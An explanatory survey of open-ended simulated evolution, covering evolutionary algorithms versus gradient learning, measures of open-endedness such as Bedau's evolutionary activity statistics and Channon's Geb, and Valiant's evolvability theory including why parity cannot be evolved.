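# Open-ended simulated evolution: why it remains unsolved, and whether it is easier than building systems that learn

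## What simulated evolution is, and what "easier" can mean

Simulated evolution is the practice of running Darwin's process, or a stripped-down version of it, on a computer. A program holds a population of candidates, which may be strings of digits, engineering designs or other programs. It copies them with random changes, and some of the copies go on to leave more copies than others. Engineers use the method to search for good designs. Researchers in artificial life, the field that builds lifelike systems in software, hardware or chemistry, have wanted something more ambitious from it: a process that keeps producing new, and sometimes more complex, forms without settling down. They call this open-ended evolution. Earth's biosphere is the only known example, according to Scientific American's *Life Evolves. Can Attempts to Create ‘Artificial Life’ Evolve, Too?*

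The biosphere also produced the human brain, which is why the subject matters to people who want to build artificial intelligence. Several writers have argued that if a blind process could produce human intelligence, engineers should be able to do it too, and fairly soon. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom) objects that observers will always find intelligent life on their own planet, however unlikely it was to arise there. Other researchers propose to repeat the process, or an abstraction of it, in software. *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) defends a programme of this kind partly on the ground that evolution has already produced intelligence once. But most simulations so far have soon reached a near-stable state and produced nothing qualitatively new afterwards, as *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Taylor, 2015) noted. Whether evolution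 could still be an easier way to capable AI than designing a system that learns depends on which procedure "evolution" refers to and what "easier" measures.

### Variation, inheritance and selection

The biologist Richard Lewontin gave the standard statement of Darwin's process in *The Units of Selection* (1970). He wrote that a population will evolve while three conditions hold: individuals differ (variation), some kinds survive and reproduce at higher rates than others (selection), and offspring resemble their parents in how well they survive and reproduce (inheritance).

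The peppered moth is an example of all three. It has a pale form and a dark form, and a single gene determines which one a moth has. Dark moths became common in Britain when industrial soot blackened the bark they rest on, and rare again after about 1970 as the bark grew cleaner. The biologist Michael Majerus released 4,864 moths in a Cambridgeshire garden from 2002 to 2007 and counted how many had vanished by four hours after sunrise. *Selective bird predation on the peppered moth* (Cook, Grant and colleagues, 2012), an analysis of his records made after his death, found that a dark moth's chance of surviving a day was about 91% of a pale moth's, with a margin of error from 84% to 97%. Majerus had watched birds take about a quarter of the moths that disappeared. Over those six years, the dark share of the local population fell from 10% to 1%.

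Selection in this case only changed the proportions of two existing forms. Building an eye takes many rounds of selection, in which mutation keeps supplying new variants and each round starts from what the last one left.

Lewontin states his principles without mentioning genes or even organisms. He cites experiments in which Sol Spiegelman's group put RNA, a molecule that carries genetic information, in a mixture of chemical building blocks and a copying enzyme. Copying errors produced variants, and those that were copied faster took over. When the mixture contained a substance that hinders copying, a resistant mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original type every 4.1. Strings of symbols in a computer's memory can evolve by the same principles.

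However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* entry describes populations that satisfy Lewontin's conditions but do not change, because selection holds several variants in balance. Similarly, Taylor concludes from sixty years of work on digital organisms that the three classic ingredients do not by themselves produce open-ended evolution. Digital organisms are computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete for memory or processor time.

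### The loop of an evolutionary algorithm

An evolutionary algorithm turns the three principles into a loop. The program makes changed copies of its current candidates, scores the copies with a rule called the fitness function, keeps those that score better, and starts again from them. The simplest version, the (1+1) EA, has one parent and one child. Hwang and Witt (2019), in *Sharp Bounds on the Runtime of the (1+1) EA via Drift Analysis*, call it probably the most fundamental search method in their field. Each step copies the parent, a string of n bits (ones and zeros), flips each bit of the copy with probability 1/n, and replaces the parent with the copy if the copy scores at least as well.

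In a simple example, each candidate is a string of ten bits, and the fitness function counts how many match a target. The parent has eight bits right and two wrong, and each bit of its child flips with probability 1/10. For the child to correct one wrong bit and change nothing else, that bit must flip (probability 0.1) and the other nine must stay the same (0.9⁹, about 0.387). Either wrong bit will do, so the chance is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 8%. Children that correct both wrong bits and break at most one right bit add a little under 1%. Roughly half of all children score worse than the parent, and the algorithm discards them. About 35% are exact copies, which are wasted too. *Towards a More Practice-Aware Runtime Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms* (Carvalho Pinto and Doerr, 2018) points out that this waste persists however long the string is, because at a mutation rate of 1/n, where n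 is the string's length, more than a third of children are identical to the parent.

With k wrong bits, the same reasoning gives (k/n)(1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹. The first factor shrinks as the string improves, because fewer wrong bits remain, while the second is constant throughout the run.

| Wrong bits left (of ten) | Chance that a child corrects exactly one and changes nothing else | Average wait for such a child |
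|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19% | 5 children |
| 4 | 15% | 6 children |
| 3 | 12% | 9 children |
| 2 | 8% | 13 children |
| 1 | 4% | 26 children |

The last bit alone takes nearly half the time. Changing the mutation rate does not help. Halving it from 1/10 to 1/20 lowers the chance of correcting the last bit from 3.9% to 3.2%, and doubling it to 1/5 lowers the chance to 2.7%, because the child then usually flips a correct bit as well. *A New Method for Lower Bounds on the Running Time* (2011) proves that 1/n is the best fixed rate on this problem for long strings.

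Selection needs far fewer tries than guessing, even though its last steps are slow. From five wrong bits, the waits in the table add up to 59 children, and the true average is a little lower because of the lucky cases. Guessing whole strings at random would take 1,024 tries on average. The gap is much larger for longer strings. For a string of a thousand bits, a formula that Hwang and Witt quote gives about 16,900 children, while the number of possible strings has 302 digits.

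This example is easier than most real problems for two reasons. Each wrong bit can be corrected independently, so there is always a next step that raises the score. The fitness function also contains the target string, so whoever wrote it already had the answer. Instead of using evolution, a person who knew how the scoring worked would flip each position once, keep the flips that raised the score, and finish within ten tries. Carvalho Pinto and Doerr say more generally that evolutionary algorithms are most useful on problems that resist mathematical analysis, and that where analysis is possible, a method built for the problem is typically much more powerful.

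### Gradient learning

Most current AI systems came from gradient learning rather than simulated evolution. Gradient learning adjusts a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers called parameters. It computes which small change to each parameter would reduce the network's error, then makes those changes.

For example, suppose a network has a single parameter, w, and multiplies its input by w. The input is 2 and the right answer is 10. If w is 3, the output is 6, and the error, measured as the square of the difference, is 4² = 16. Calculus gives the slope of the error as −16, which means that a tiny increase in w reduces the error by about 16 times as much. The algorithm uses this slope to choose how to change w, rather than trying random changes to see what happens. It raises w by a small multiple of the slope's size, such as 0.05 × 16 = 0.8, which brings the output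 to 7.6 and the error down to about 5.8. The next step reduces the error to about 2.1, and later steps continue in the same way.

The advantage grows with size. For a network with a million parameters, backpropagation works backwards from the error to calculate all million slopes, using roughly as much computation as a few ordinary runs of the network. The (1+1) EA gets only one yes-or-no answer for each child it tests, which is whether the child is at least as good as its parent. Alan Turing (1950) wrote that if a teacher can communicate only by reward and punishment, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot, roughly speaking, exceed the number of rewards and punishments. If each position in the ten-bit problem can instead hold any number between 0 and 1, and the error is the squared distance from the target, one step down the slopes moves both wrong positions towards their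 targets and leaves the eight right ones unchanged.

Gradient learning requires the error to change smoothly as the parameters change. A program's text does not meet this requirement, because altering one character may crash the program. An evolutionary algorithm needs only a score, so it can work on almost anything that a computer can copy, alter and test.

### Three procedures that share a name

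Much confusion in this subject comes from using the same word for procedures whose results could prove different things. The ten-bit example is a search for a fixed goal. A person chooses the fitness function, and success means scoring highly on it. Such a search can be useful and can reach its goal in surprising ways, but it has nothing left to find once all ten bits are right.

In simulated evolution with no set goal, the designer supplies a world and its rules instead of a fitness function. In Tierra, a system built by the ecologist Thomas Ray, digital organisms copy themselves, mutate and compete, and those that copy themselves more become more common. Taylor calls this intrinsic natural selection. Each organism is also part of the others' environment, so a change in one lineage can alter which traits help the others reproduce. This kind of simulated evolution is the closest to evolution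 on Earth, and it is where researchers have looked for open-ended evolution.

The newest procedure keeps the loop but replaces random mutation with a trained model, usually a language model. The model reads a candidate program and writes an altered version, which is kept or discarded based on an automatic test. Turing anticipated something like this when he wrote that an experimenter "is not restricted to random mutations" and, after tracing a weakness to its cause, can probably think of a change that will fix it. But a model that proposes sensible changes has already learned a great deal from human-written text and code, mostly by gradient learning. The system's discoveries therefore depend on the model's training as well as on selection, and they are poor evidence that random mutation would have produced the same results.

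### Three routes to capable AI

One way to build a mind is to evolve it, by setting up a population and an environment and letting selection act. On Earth this process had two layers. Evolution was the outer search for a program, and it found an inner algorithm, the brain, which does most of its learning within a single lifetime. A second way is to design the learning algorithm by hand and train it on data, as the builders of today's large neural networks do. The third is to understand intelligence well enough to program it directly.

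Turing considered all of them. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and estimated that at this rate sixty workers might program the machine directly in fifty years, if none of their work had to be discarded. (That comes to about a billion digits, which is also the most storage he thought a machine would need to pass for human in conversation, at least with a blind interlocutor.) He wanted a faster method, so he proposed programming a child's mind and then educating it. The experimenter could not expect to find a good child machine at the first attempt, and would have to try one, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing explicitly compared this process to evolution, with the structure of the child machine as the hereditary material, changes to it as mutations, and the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He hoped it would be faster than natural evolution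 because the experimenter could apply intelligence.

So the routes mix, and writers divide them differently. Clune contrasts a "manual" path, on which people discover the building blocks of intelligence one by one and assemble them, with an "AI-generating algorithm" that finds the blocks automatically. Most of the blocks on his list (attention mechanisms, learning-rate schedules, memory modules) are parts of systems that learn. His manual path therefore includes most of what people now do on the second route, and arguing for his alternative doesn't imply that training neural networks has failed. An AI-generating algorithm also doesn't have to be evolutionary, because its outer search could use gradients too.

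### What "easier" can mean

People who call evolution the easier route may mean that it leaves fewer ideas to discover. The (1+1) EA takes four lines, whereas Clune lists dozens of building blocks for the manual path and says that the list is far from complete and that nobody knows how to combine them. But those four lines have not been enough. If open-ended evolution needs an ingredient that nobody has identified, then the evolutionary route also has an idea left to discover, and even one missing idea can hold up a project.

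"Easier" may also mean less computing, which researchers count in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on numbers with a decimal point. Natural evolution required an amount of computing that Clune calls "unfathomable". Direct programming would require far less. Turing thought that the machines of 1950 were probably fast enough already, and that the main problem was knowing what to write.

The third meaning of "easier" is that people have to design less. Clune's best example is computer vision. Researchers first tried to program vision by hand, then designed detectors for edges and textures and let a learning algorithm combine them. From about 2012 they let the algorithm learn the whole system, which worked better. Evolution seems to take this trend to its limit, since nobody designed the brain. In a simulation, though, people may still have to do the design work, but less visibly, when they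 write the fitness function, as in the ten-bit example, or the rules of the artificial world.

The same route can be easier by one of these measures and harder by another, and the history of evolution on Earth does not settle which measure should count. In slides on the evolutionary argument, Shulman notes that evolution had large populations and a great many generations of random mutation, while people have theory, planning and foresight but less time and fewer resources. Fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission were hard for evolution and relatively easy for an industrial civilisation. He treats evolution's record on a problem as an upper limit on its difficulty, and people may solve it far more easily by another method. Clune accepts that his approach will need extraordinary amounts of computing but still thinks, with high uncertainty, that it is more likely than the manual path to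 produce general AI first. He expects computing to keep growing exponentially, and an algorithm of this kind can use the extra computing without new ideas from people.

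## How open-endedness is defined and measured

Researchers have not agreed on a test for whether a simulation is still evolving in an open-ended way or has stalled. *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (Soros, Adams and colleagues, 2024) lists definitions going back to the 1990s that differ over what has to continue. One requires that complexity could increase indefinitely, while another requires only that new forms keep appearing. A third, from the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, requires far more possible types than there are individuals. The search over thousand-bit strings in the previous section easily meets this condition, since it holds only two strings at a time, yet it is finished once it finds its target.

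Definitions based on complexity have a similar problem. *Passing the ALife test* (Channon, 2001) recounts that Chrystopher Nehaniv defined open-ended evolution as unbounded growth in a complexity measure and then proved that a trivial system meets this definition. Time is another difficulty, because a curve that has risen for a million steps may flatten afterwards. *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (2025) cites a broader objection from Stepney and Hickinbotham, who argue that a truly open-ended system will move outside any measure fixed in advance.

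Two trivial programs are useful for testing any proposed measure. The first is a random-number generator, which almost never repeats a long number but never builds on its earlier output. The second is a population of strings in which longer strings leave more copies, but the extra symbols have no other effect. Taylor, Bedau and colleagues (2016), in *Open-Ended Evolution*, mention selection for longer strings as a trivial way to keep producing new adaptive traits forever.

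### Evolutionary activity

The best-known test comes from Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*. They reasoned that an innovation which matters will persist. The researcher first chooses what to count as a component, such as a gene, a whole genotype or a family of species. Each component i has a counter, aᵢ(t), that goes up by one for every time step in which the component exists. In this version of the test, a component's activity is simply its age, and it drops out of the count when the component goes extinct. Four statistics follow:

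- Diversity, D(t), is the number of components present at time t.
- Total activity is A(t) = Σ aᵢ(t), the sum of the counters of all components present.
- Mean activity is A(t)/D(t).
- New activity is (1/D(t)) Σ aᵢ(t), where the sum includes only components whose activity lies between two limits, a₀ and a₁.

The lower limit excludes components that may have survived so far by luck, and the upper limit excludes those too old to count as new.

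Suppose component X appears at step 1, Y at step 5 and Z at step 10. Y dies out after step 10, and the limits for new activity are 5 and 7.

| Step | X | Y | Z | Diversity | Total activity | Mean activity | New activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 17 | 5.7 | 6/3 = 2 |
| 11 | 11 | extinct | 2 | 2 | 13 | 6.5 | 0 |
| 15 | 15 | extinct | 6 | 2 | 21 | 10.5 | 6/2 = 3 |
| 25 | 25 | extinct | 16 | 2 | 41 | 20.5 | 0 |

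Between steps 15 and 25, total activity nearly doubles only because X and Z grow older. Nothing new arrives in that time and new activity falls to zero, which is why the test uses both statistics.

Some components last a long time by chance, so Bedau and colleagues run a control, called a neutral shadow, beside each simulation. Whenever an organism reproduces or dies in the real run, a randomly chosen member of the shadow population does the same. The shadow has the same births, deaths and mutation rate as the real run, but being better does not help a variant last. They set the limits for new activity just below and above the age at which a component is equally likely to have come from either run. They also subtract the shadow's activity from the real run's, which leaves only the persistence that chance does not explain.

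The long-term trends then put a system in one of three classes.

| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no adaptive activity | bounded | zero | zero |
| 2: bounded adaptive activity | bounded | positive | bounded |
| 3: unbounded adaptive activity | unbounded | positive | bounded |

A measure counts as "unbounded" here only if its highest value so far keeps growing at least in proportion to time. Diversity that grew forever, but only as the square root of time, would count as bounded.

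A random-number generator falls into class 1 because each number lasts only one step, which is too short to count as new activity. Bedau and colleagues ran something close to this case by setting a simulation's mutation rate near its maximum. Almost every child had its own genotype and diversity stayed very high, but the run looked just like its shadow.

The lengthening strings are harder to rule out. Suppose that each position in the string is a component and that the string gains one position per step. Diversity and mean activity both rise without limit, but the formula for new activity divides by diversity, so new activity tends to zero and the system fails the test. With limits of 5 and 7, for example, new activity is (5 + 6 + 7)/10 = 1.8 when the string has ten positions and 0.018 when it has a thousand. If the string doubles at every step instead, half its positions are always one step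 old, a quarter are two steps old, and so on. Mean activity then settles at 2 and new activity at about 0.3 while diversity grows without limit, which puts the system in class 3, provided that the shadow's strings don't lengthen too. No real computer could keep this up, since the string would pass a trillion positions after 40 steps, but the formulas alone do not exclude useless growth.

### The fossil record and the first simulations

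Bedau and colleagues applied the statistics to two fossil catalogues, one of 7,111 families from all kingdoms of life and one of 3,358 families of marine animals. They put the biosphere in class 3 because, despite the mass extinctions, diversity rose over the whole period since the Cambrian explosion, new activity stayed positive and mean activity stayed bounded.

Bedau and colleagues judged simulations against this result, although it rests on weaker evidence than the simulations do. The fossil data had no shadow for comparison. They argued that a badly adapted family would probably have died out before leaving a trace, so appearing in the fossil record was itself good evidence of adaptation. They also acknowledged a bias called the pull of the present, in which diversity seems to rise simply because there are more recent fossils to study than old ones. The rise also cannot continue forever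 on a finite planet. Maley, in *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution*, suggested that life is still in a growth phase, far below the limit set by the Earth's matter and energy.

The main simulation they tested was Echo, in which John Holland had tried to show natural selection creating complex structures. Its agents collect resources, fight, trade and mate, and they copy themselves when they have gathered enough. Bedau and colleagues varied the mutation rate, the frequency of interactions and the tax on agents' resources. Many settings gave class 1. Intermediate mutation rates with frequent interactions and a fairly high tax gave class 2, and no setting gave class 3. *A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems* (Bedau, Snyder and colleagues, 1997) had compared the biosphere with artificial systems including Evita, a relative of Tierra, and Evita's diversity was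 also bounded. At the end of the 1998 paper, Bedau and colleagues wrote that they suspected no existing artificial system was in class 3.

Maley tried to build a system with unbounded activity, using models as simple as he could make them. In one, parasites spread across a grid of hosts, and the parasites whose 32 bits best matched those of their host displaced their neighbours. He stopped the run when half the grid was full, before diversity could reach its limit, and argued that the model showed unbounded activity. But he called the success underwhelming and concluded that open-ended evolution must involve more than the statistics measured. Channon rejected the claim of unbounded activity because the model had produced less new activity than its shadow and Maley had examined only its initial growth.

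### Geb, the simulation that passed

Channon's own system, Geb, is a world of 20 by 20 squares with at most 400 agents. Each agent's genome encodes rules for growing a small neural network, which controls whether the agent turns, moves, mates with the agent in front of it or kills it. Geb has no fitness function. In every run Channon reported, agents of the first species to dominate turned in circles while trying to mate and kill at the same time. They took signals from their neighbours that kept them all turning. Later, "rebels" evolved that responded to those signals by turning to face the circling agents and attacking them.

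Channon used parts of the growth rules as components and counted only rules that the agents used in their development. A typical run lasted six million steps and included more than 580 million births. The small world kept diversity bounded, but mean activity rose much faster than in the shadow and new activity stayed positive. Seventeen of the twenty runs followed this pattern. Total activity equals diversity times mean activity, so it can also grow without limit when only mean activity does. Bedau and colleagues had noted this possibility but had not observed it, and Channon added it to class 3. Geb therefore passed, although in the biosphere diversity grew and mean activity stayed bounded.

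Channon then criticised the test that his system, Geb, had passed. After millions of steps the shadow population no longer resembled the real one, so it could not show what chance alone would have done to the real population. The mean was also a poor statistic, because when diversity is bounded, a single component that never dies, such as component X in the table above, makes the mean grow for ever. When he used the median instead, the difference between Geb and its shadow appeared to be bounded, though he trusted that result no more than the others. In 2001 he called his results encouraging but not conclusive.

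In *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents*, Channon (2006) fixed both faults. The program reset the shadow to match the real population every thousand steps. A component gained a point if it survived the interval only in the real run and lost one if it survived only in the shadow, so it earned nothing if chance would have preserved it too. Under these rules, even the median kept rising. Of twenty runs, three nearly died out, two stopped because the only remaining species no longer reproduced, and the other 15 passed. The revised test also excludes purely random selection, under which each component's score would drift around zero.

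Channon reports that Stout and Spector (2005) tried and failed to get deliberately lifeless systems into class 3. They found that with simple fitness functions, a system tends to gain innovation only by losing persistence. Channon argued that longer genomes would not be enough to reach class 3 either, because a system that only produces equivalent variants can use only a limited number at once and loses the activity of each one it drops.

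Even so, nobody could say what behaviours later evolved in Geb. Channon found most of the evolved networks too complicated to interpret. He described circling agents and rebels, but could say only that later species shared some of their characteristics and were different. Each network could have at most 20 neurons, but the rules for growing it could become longer and more specific, and Channon expected a larger share of the rules to be interchangeable as this happened. Activity could therefore accumulate in the rules while behaviour changed much less. Evidence of a long sequence of new behaviours would settle this, but Taylor and colleagues reported that no one had conclusively observed one.

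Researchers must decide which components to count before they measure, so Bedau and colleagues admitted that their statistics would not directly register a new kind of component. If single cells combined into bodies, a count of cell types might show a burst of activity but would not identify the bodies as new individuals. Few researchers use the test, but *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) calls it the best method available and proposes refinements.

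### More than one kind of open-endedness

Taylor and colleagues reported on a workshop on open-ended evolution held in York in July 2015. The participants concluded that several kinds are worth studying, so anyone who claims to have achieved open-ended evolution should specify which kind. Some hallmarks involve novelty, including new adaptations, new kinds of entity, improvements in the ability to evolve, and major transitions, in which individuals combine into a larger individual that reproduces as a unit, as cells did in animals. Others involve the complexity of the organisms or of their interactions. Channon argued against including complexity in the definition, because researchers could then no longer ask whether open-ended evolution causes complexity.

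They also distinguished the hallmarks of open-ended evolution, which an observer can see, from the mechanisms that might produce them. A large population, for example, may be necessary for open-ended evolution but is not evidence of it. Hintze (2019) later presented a simple system that he claimed met every proposed requirement, and suggested that researchers concentrate on defining complexity and diversity. Taylor (2020), in *The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)*, agreed that those terms need precise definitions but maintained that open-endedness is worth studying in its own right.

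Because every run is finite, the report recommends weaker claims that a researcher can check, such as that a measure kept rising up to a stated number of generations. A researcher can also fit curves with and without a ceiling to the data and see which fits better. David Ackley proposed another check, which he calls indefinite scalability. When a run reaches its ceiling, the researcher gives it more memory or space and sees whether the ceiling rises.

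Taylor (2018), in *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them*, sorts novelty by how much of an observer's description of the system it forces the observer to change. He starts from a model of the system and a set of more general concepts used to build that model, an idea he takes from Banzhaf and colleagues (2016). His examples include simulated creatures that can at first only slither:

- Exploratory novelty fits the existing model, as when a creature evolves limbs of a length not seen before.
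- Expansive novelty requires a new model but no new concepts. If a creature starts to walk on legs, that is a new instance of moving forward on land.
- Transformational novelty requires a new concept, as when a creature that lived on the ground starts to fly.

A system has a given kind of open-endedness if it keeps producing adaptive novelties of that kind. Banzhaf and colleagues did not count the exploratory kind as open-ended, but Taylor does, because a fixed space of possibilities can be too large for evolution to exhaust within the lifetime of the universe.

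Taylor's scheme excludes random numbers because they are not adaptations. Strings that only get longer are exploratory at most, since length is already a quantity in the model. Taylor notes that a longer genome helps to produce the other kinds only if the extra genes can specify new traits. However, the scheme yields no score, and its classifications depend on how the system was first described. An observer who had described the creatures only by the positions and speeds of their body parts could classify flight as exploratory.

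At York, Emily Dolson asked what might prevent a system from being open-ended. She and her colleagues identified four barriers, each with a quantity to estimate over an interval of time. Change potential is how much the make-up of the population will change, and novelty potential is how many entirely new strategies will appear. Complexity potential is how much the complexity of the most complex individual is expected to rise, and ecosystem potential is the expected rise in meaningful diversity. Novelty requires change, and growth in complexity or in the ecosystem requires novelty. Dolson and colleagues developed this approach into a set of measures, the MODES toolbox (2019), which *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025) lists among the more comprehensive ones now in use.

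Separate measures can show where a system gets stuck. For example, a population that only cycles through old strategies keeps changing but produces nothing new. Raw counts of change and novelty would be high even for a random-number generator, so they mean little until researchers filter out the variants that appear and vanish by chance.

Complexity must also be defined carefully. If it means the length of the shortest program that can print a string, random strings are the most complex. If it means the length of the genome, the useless strings grow more complex forever. *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* (2016) points to two measures that rate random strings low. Logical depth is roughly the time the shortest program takes to produce the string, and sophistication is the part of the string's description that captures structure rather than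 noise.

### Novelty and learnability

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness relative to an observer who tries to predict what a system will produce. The system generates a sequence of artifacts, which may be organisms, designs or strategies in a game. After seeing the first t of them, the observer predicts artifact T with an error ℓ(t, T), and E denotes the average over chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

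- Novelty: for every t and every T > t there is a later artifact T′ that is harder to predict from the same history, so that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- Learnability: more history always helps, so that E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)] whenever t < t′ < T.

Their example of randomness is a television that shows only noise. Once the observer learns the statistics of the noise, no later picture is harder to predict than any other, so novelty ends. If someone keeps switching channels at random, something new always appears, but the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one, so the sequence isn't learnable. Neither case counts as open-ended under their definition. An earlier definition by Sigaud and colleagues (2023) requires only that something new to the observer keeps arriving, which does not clearly exclude noise.

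Useless growth can also meet this definition. For example, a string could gain one random bit per step and keep its earlier bits. An observer who has seen it at step 3 knows three of the ten bits it will have at step 10, and three of the twenty it will have at step 20. If the error is the number of unknown bits, an observer who has seen step t has an error of T − t for step T. This error grows for later strings and shrinks as the observer sees more, so both conditions hold even though the bits do nothing. A possible answer from Hughes and colleagues is that the choice of error expresses what the observer finds interesting, so an observer who cared about what the string does would choose an error that ignored idle bits. But someone then has to decide what counts as doing something, and the definition doesn't specify how.

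It also covers systems that involve no simulated evolution. Hughes and colleagues count the successive strategies of AlphaGo, a program that learned Go partly by playing against itself, as open-ended for human observers. They also count AdA, an agent trained on tasks drawn from 25 billion variants, but only for about a month of training, after which novelty levelled off. This breadth is useful for comparing evolution with other kinds of learning, but it means that a system can qualify without providing evidence on whether mutation and selection can repeat in simulation what happened in nature.

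### Measures from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has added measures, but *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) still reports no full consensus on a definition. *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* uses a neural network to capture how varied behaviour is in Lenia, a simulated world of moving, lifelike patterns. It adopts the three types of novelty from Banzhaf and colleagues but aims only at the two less radical ones. It studies what sustains novelty and does not try to measure open-endedness itself.

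*Directing Open-Ended Evolution in Artificial Life via Multi-Scale Path Divergence* (2026) proposes an explicit formula as an alternative to neural-network scores, which are hard to interpret. The formula measures how much the pattern of change in a system's states differs between observation windows of different lengths. The paper leaves a numerical comparison with the neural-network scores to later work. Researchers can use the formula to analyse a finished run or as a fitness function that steers evolution. If it is the fitness function, a high score shows only that selection raised the score, so a claim that the system is open-ended would need evidence from another measure.

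## Theory: what evolutionary search can reach, and how fast

A measure of open-endedness can show that a simulation has stalled, but not what a longer run would have reached. Mathematicians and computer scientists have proved limits on what selection can reach and how fast. Most of their theorems assume a fixed target, so we need to check whether each one holds for evolution without one.

### Evolution as a restricted kind of learning

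Valiant (2009), in *Evolvability*, asked which biological mechanisms selection can produce with realistic populations in a realistic time. He describes a mechanism as a function that takes n conditions, each true or false, and answers yes or no. The conditions might be which proteins a cell is already making, and the answer whether it should make one more. For every combination of conditions there is a best answer, which an "ideal function" f supplies. If yes counts as +1 and no as −1, the performance of an organism's actual function r is

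Perf(r) = Σ f(x) r(x) D(x),

where the sum runs over all combinations x, and D(x) is how often x occurs. An organism that always gives the best answer scores 1, one that guesses scores 0 on average, and one that is always wrong scores −1.

In each generation the current genome produces a limited number of mutants, and each mutant meets a limited sample of conditions. If some mutants beat the parent by more than a set tolerance, one of them replaces it. Otherwise the next genome is one about as good as the parent, possibly the parent itself. Valiant calls a class of functions evolvable if this process almost always gets close to any target in the class, from any starting genome, with feasible resources. The numbers of mutants, samples and generations are feasible if they grow no faster than a fixed power of n and of the accuracy demanded, which rules out numbers that double with each added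 condition.

Selection in this model responds only to the total score. Mutation cannot depend on which cases the organism got wrong, because Valiant assumes the relationship between genes and behaviour is too complicated for that.

He proved that one simple class is evolvable when all combinations of conditions are equally common. These functions, called monotone conjunctions, answer yes only if every condition on some list is true. Suppose the target's list is 1, 2, 3. The genome has its own list, and a mutation adds, removes or swaps one condition. Selection could take this path:

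| Genome's list | Share of cases answered wrongly | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| empty (always yes) | 7/8 | −0.75 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1, 4 | 1/4 | 0.5 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 1/8 | 0.75 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1/16 | 0.875 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 1 |

Condition 4 is irrelevant, but adding it first helps because it makes the organism answer yes less often. Selection removes it at the end. With 100 conditions there are about 10³⁰ possible lists, but each generation requires only about 10,000 mutants, and the number of generations grows only slightly faster than the number of conditions.

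Feasible evolution can still require a very large number of experiences. In Valiant's proof, the number for each mutant grows as (n/ε)⁶, where n is the number of conditions and ε is the permitted error. For 100 conditions and an error of 0.1, that is about 10¹⁸, ignoring constant factors. A better proof might show that far fewer are enough, since Valiant was only separating polynomial from exponential growth. Fidalgo and Ye (2025), who simulated the model on six classes of function, describe the theory as largely untested in experiments.

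### Parity, which selection cannot find

Vitaly Feldman proved in 2008 that the evolvable functions are exactly those that a program can learn from correlational statistical queries. In each query, the program submits a function and receives an estimate of its correlation with the target, averaged over all cases. It never receives individual examples. This average is Valiant's measure of performance, so a program can imitate evolution by querying the score of each mutant.

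For the other, more surprising half of the proof, Feldman designed genomes that store the state of a learning program, with mutations arranged so that whether a mutant survives determines the answer to the program's next query. Evolution can therefore learn whatever such a program can, given the right genome and mutations. The proof gives no reason to think that such genomes exist in nature or would arise in a simulation.

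A program could also query other averages, such as how often the target's output is yes when condition 5 is true. For yes-or-no functions, these queries add no power if the designer of the genome knows how often each case occurs. *Quantum advantage for learning shallow neural networks with natural data distributions* (2025) points out that they can add power for functions with real-number outputs.

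Parity functions show what learning from averages leaves out. A parity function answers yes if an odd number of the conditions on its list are true. Suppose there are three conditions, the list is unknown, and a learner sees these examples:

| Condition 1 | Condition 2 | Condition 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | yes |
| false | true | true | yes |
| true | true | true | no |

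Let s₁ be 1 if condition 1 is on the list and 0 if not, and likewise for s₂ and s₃. The first example means that s₁ + s₂ is odd, the second that s₂ + s₃ is odd, and the third that s₁ + s₂ + s₃ is even. The first and third together imply that s₃ is 1. It then follows from the second that s₂ is 0, and from the first that s₁ is 1, so the list contains conditions 1 and 3. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the general case the same way, as a system of linear equations. With 100 conditions, slightly more than 100 random examples are usually enough.

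*LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025) shows with a short calculation that two parity functions with different lists agree on exactly half of all cases. A genome whose list has one mistake therefore scores 0 on average, the same as one whose list is completely wrong. Only the exact list scores higher, so selection can't favor lists that are partly right.

Genomes that encode other kinds of function do not help either. The squares of any function's correlations with all the parity functions add up to at most 1, so a query that can detect correlations down to 0.001 can detect at most a million parity functions. With 100 conditions there are about 10³⁰ parity functions, so a learner would need something like 10²⁴ queries. Michael Kearns had already proved in 1998 that statistical queries cannot learn parity efficiently, and Valiant concluded that parity is not evolvable with any genome. He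 accepts that parity looks biologically unnatural, and takes this as a prediction of his theory, which implies that evolution cannot have depended on functions of this kind.

Short lists of conditions are much easier. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) cites a result that the number of queries for a list of k conditions out of d grows as dᵏ. There are only 161,700 ways to choose three conditions from 100, so a population could try them all.

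Intermediate rewards can make long lists manageable too. Suppose the target's list contains 50 of the 100 conditions, but the environment first rewards the parity of two of them, then of three, and so on. The first stage has 4,950 candidates and each later stage has fewer than 100, so there are fewer than 10,000 in all. Valiant thinks that life evolved in this general way, which he calls "evolvable target pursuit". The functions that evolve in one stage become inputs to the next, and in his account circuits of any complexity can build up as long as each layer is beneficial by itself.

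Valiant's theorems apply to each stage, in which the target is fixed, and extend to a target that drifts slowly enough for selection to keep up. But they take the sequence of targets as given. In evolution without a set goal, the organisms and their environment have to generate that sequence, and the theory does not specify when they will.

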